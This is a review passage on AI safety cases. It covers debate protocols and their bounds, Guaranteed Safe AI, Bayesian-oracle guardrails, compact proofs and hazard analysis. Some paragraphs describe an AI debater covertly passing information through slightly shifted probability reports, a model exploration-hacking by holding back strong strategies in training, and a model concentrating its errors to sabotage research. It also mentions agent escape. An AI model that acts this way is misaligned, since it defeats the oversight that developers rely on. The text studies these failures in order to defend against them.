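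Over d levels, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/s^d. With s = 4 and five levels, this is one in 1,024. The guarantee is loose, but it holds for every question and whatever Alice does. Each new debate uses fresh random choices, so repeated debates are independent by design, whereas users of a held-out test have to assume that their cases are independent. Repeating the debate about 3,070 times therefore catches a false answer with 95% probability, while checking every branch with 99 sub-claims at each level would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

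Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, so training no longer has to find an equilibrium in which the estimator's play depends on the prover's. Bob follows a fixed procedure that a developer could in principle run as ordinary code, so only Alice would need training. The same paper proves that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

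That result concerns how many judgements it takes to find a flaw when the debaters cannot find it themselves. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the bits of a debate's transcript that a judge must inspect. For a question that a circuit with a billion gates could answer, the judge needs to inspect only about 33 bits. Both theorems assume that the judge answers the final small question correctly. If people share a bias on that question, repeating the debate does not correct the mistake.

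A correct verdict may not be enough for safety either. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many honest arguments can win a debate, and a debater can choose among them for its own reasons. They study an earlier protocol in which a debater reports a probability at every step and the judge tolerates small errors. The debater can shift each report slightly to pass on information about an unrelated matter and still win, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for persistent bias across several rounds, which reduces the information a debater can pass on this way but does not eliminate it.

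Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap. A research paper could mislead its readers while containing only true statements, and a debate about whether it contains false claims might not reveal this.

### Exploration, retraining and the errors that remain

The first claim fails if a model engages in exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding good strategies in training so that they are not reinforced. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument because it does not want people to learn of it. The rewards would then level off as if the game had reached equilibrium. The sketch requires evidence that this has not happened, called an exploration guarantee, but describes getting one as an open problem. One option it suggests is to freeze the prover and keep training its opponent. If the prover's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that the prover was not holding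 back.

The third claim depends on continued training during deployment. The developers use debate to assess every action the agent takes and retrain it at regular intervals with the same rewards as before, so the agent keeps learning from new cases if the work changes. The argument therefore needs no bound on the distance between test and deployment data, which is usually unknown. But the agent can do some damage before each round of retraining, so the argument works only if a few bad actions are tolerable.

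Section 1's limit on the total shortfall grew with the square root of the number of decisions, and it assumed a perfect training objective. For an imperfect objective, the sketch adds a second term equal to the worst damage from one decision times the error rate times the number of decisions. With this term, the limit on average harm per decision no longer shrinks towards zero as the system runs longer.

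For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error is as harmful as possible, then consider whether there could be enough errors for sabotage. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run with an error rate of 1%, so the expected number of bad actions is 100, and sabotage takes 200. If errors are independent, the chance of 200 or more is below one in a quadrillion. If they are not, the average only guarantees that this chance is at most 50%, because half the runs could have 200 errors and the rest none. A model trying to sabotage research would have reason to concentrate its errors in this way. Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre after each run to make coordination harder. They also put the final paper through several debates and use it only if it passes them all.

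They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. For high-stakes uses, the third and fourth claims both fail because a single error could cause harm before any retraining.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes guaranteeing a system's effects on the world rather than the accuracy of its answers. This guarantee requires a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may show that harm is impossible or put a limit on its probability.

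For a system that adjusts insulin doses, the world model might predict a patient's glucose from doses, meals and exercise. The specification might require the chance of dangerously low glucose in the next six hours to stay below one in 100,000. The verifier would approve a dose only if given a proof that the dose meets this requirement. Because the proof is about the dose, the large neural network that proposes it can remain a black box.

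Critics object most to the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, and that our models of biology and society are too inaccurate, and our data about their current state too incomplete, for a proof to give a strong guarantee about the world. For example, if the glucose model leaves out a drug the patient takes, the patient may be harmed even though the proof is correct.

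Supporters reply that an incomplete model can still be conservative. It can allow for a range of possible responses to insulin, and a monitor can switch to a simple backup controller when measurements fall outside that range. This helps, but each extra possibility loosens the limit on harm. A model that allowed for every drug might not show any dose to be safe. The monitor also has to detect the problem before the harm is done, which is easier for glucose than for a released pathogen.

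The specification is also a problem, because people cannot write down everything they mean by harm. A system could keep a patient's glucose in range by making them eat constantly. Supporters reply that many useful tasks have narrow requirements that engineers can write down, and that any safety case has to define unacceptable outcomes somehow. This is a good defence of the approach for insulin pumps or power grids, but a much weaker one for a general-purpose assistant.

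### When the right model of the world is unknown

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, drop the requirement for one agreed world model. Their proposed guardrail assigns a probability to each of many theories of how the world works and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Before each action, it calculates an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory, without knowing which theory that is, and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

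A simple version of the argument assumes that the true theory generates the data. The average of 1 divided by that theory's current probability then never increases, so the chance that its probability ever falls to a twentieth of its initial value or lower is at most 5%. If it started at 1%, the guardrail can ignore every theory whose probability is 0.05% or lower and use the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives.

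This limit can be very loose. Suppose one theory with a probability of 0.1% gives an action a 40% chance of causing harm, and the others give it almost none. The average estimate is about 0.04%, but the limit is 40%. A cautious guardrail would block the action, and might block many harmless ones for similar reasons.

The argument also requires the true theory to be on the list, with a known minimum initial probability. If the list contains every theory that can be described in 100 bits or fewer, that minimum might be around 2^−100. Ruling out a dangerous theory would then take a lot of data, much as a model with a long description needs many examples before a compression bound becomes useful. Nobody has yet solved the problem of searching such a list for the most alarming theory, and someone still has to define harm.

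### Proofs about the network itself

Compact proofs need no theory of the outside world, because they concern only what a network computes. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest number in a short list. There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, so running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. Testing every input is impossible for a language model, because the number of possible 1,000-token prompts has about 4,700 digits.

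A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once by assuming the worst about whatever it does not check. It might show that the model always attends much more to the largest number than to the others, and copies whatever it attends to. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally gave looser limits, but the loosening was smaller when the proofs used an accurate account of the model's mechanism. A loose limit here can therefore be a sign that researchers have not understood the mechanism.

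The remaining looseness comes largely from noise in the weights. Small errors with no pattern mostly cancel out when the model runs, but a proof that cannot describe them has to assume the worst case, in which they all push in the same direction. These worst cases accumulate layer by layer, which is a serious obstacle for larger models because they have many more layers.

Compact proofs also need a mathematical definition of the right answer. This is easy to write when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but defining "does not sabotage research" mathematically raises the specification problem again.

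### What safety engineers find missing

The debate sketch is less open than most AI safety cases to the complaint that they rest on tests at the point of release, because its first three claims are about how developers train the system and keep training it. But Feakins and colleagues also object that these cases neglect hazard analysis. In established practice, engineers list the events that could cause harm and try to remove each hazard. They then reduce the risks that remain, and a named person decides whether to accept what is left. The debate sketch identifies three ways its agent could cause harm but works through only research sabotage. It leaves the other two, malicious code and the agent's escape, for similar arguments.

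Feakins and colleagues also criticise the structure of some published cases. One attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. The same mistake is easy to make with a theorem, because a theorem looks conclusive. For example, a case might support the claim that "the judge prevents harmful replies" with only a certificate for the safety judge's average error. It would still need to explain which errors matter and what happens after one.

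Hazard analysis would give each theorem a specific role and turn its assumptions into requirements that someone has to keep meeting. For example, the debate sketch's third claim assumes regular retraining, so the operations team would need a maximum interval between retraining runs, a log of those runs and a rule for stopping the agent if one is late. Without these, a week's pause for maintenance could invalidate the claim without anyone noticing.

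It would also help with the missing thresholds. Many industries use safety integrity levels, which set how reliable a safety function must be according to the risk it has to reduce. Feakins and colleagues suggest developing equivalent standards for frontier AI. Engineers choose the level before they collect the evidence, because a developer who computes a 35% error limit first can always choose a tolerance that the limit meets.
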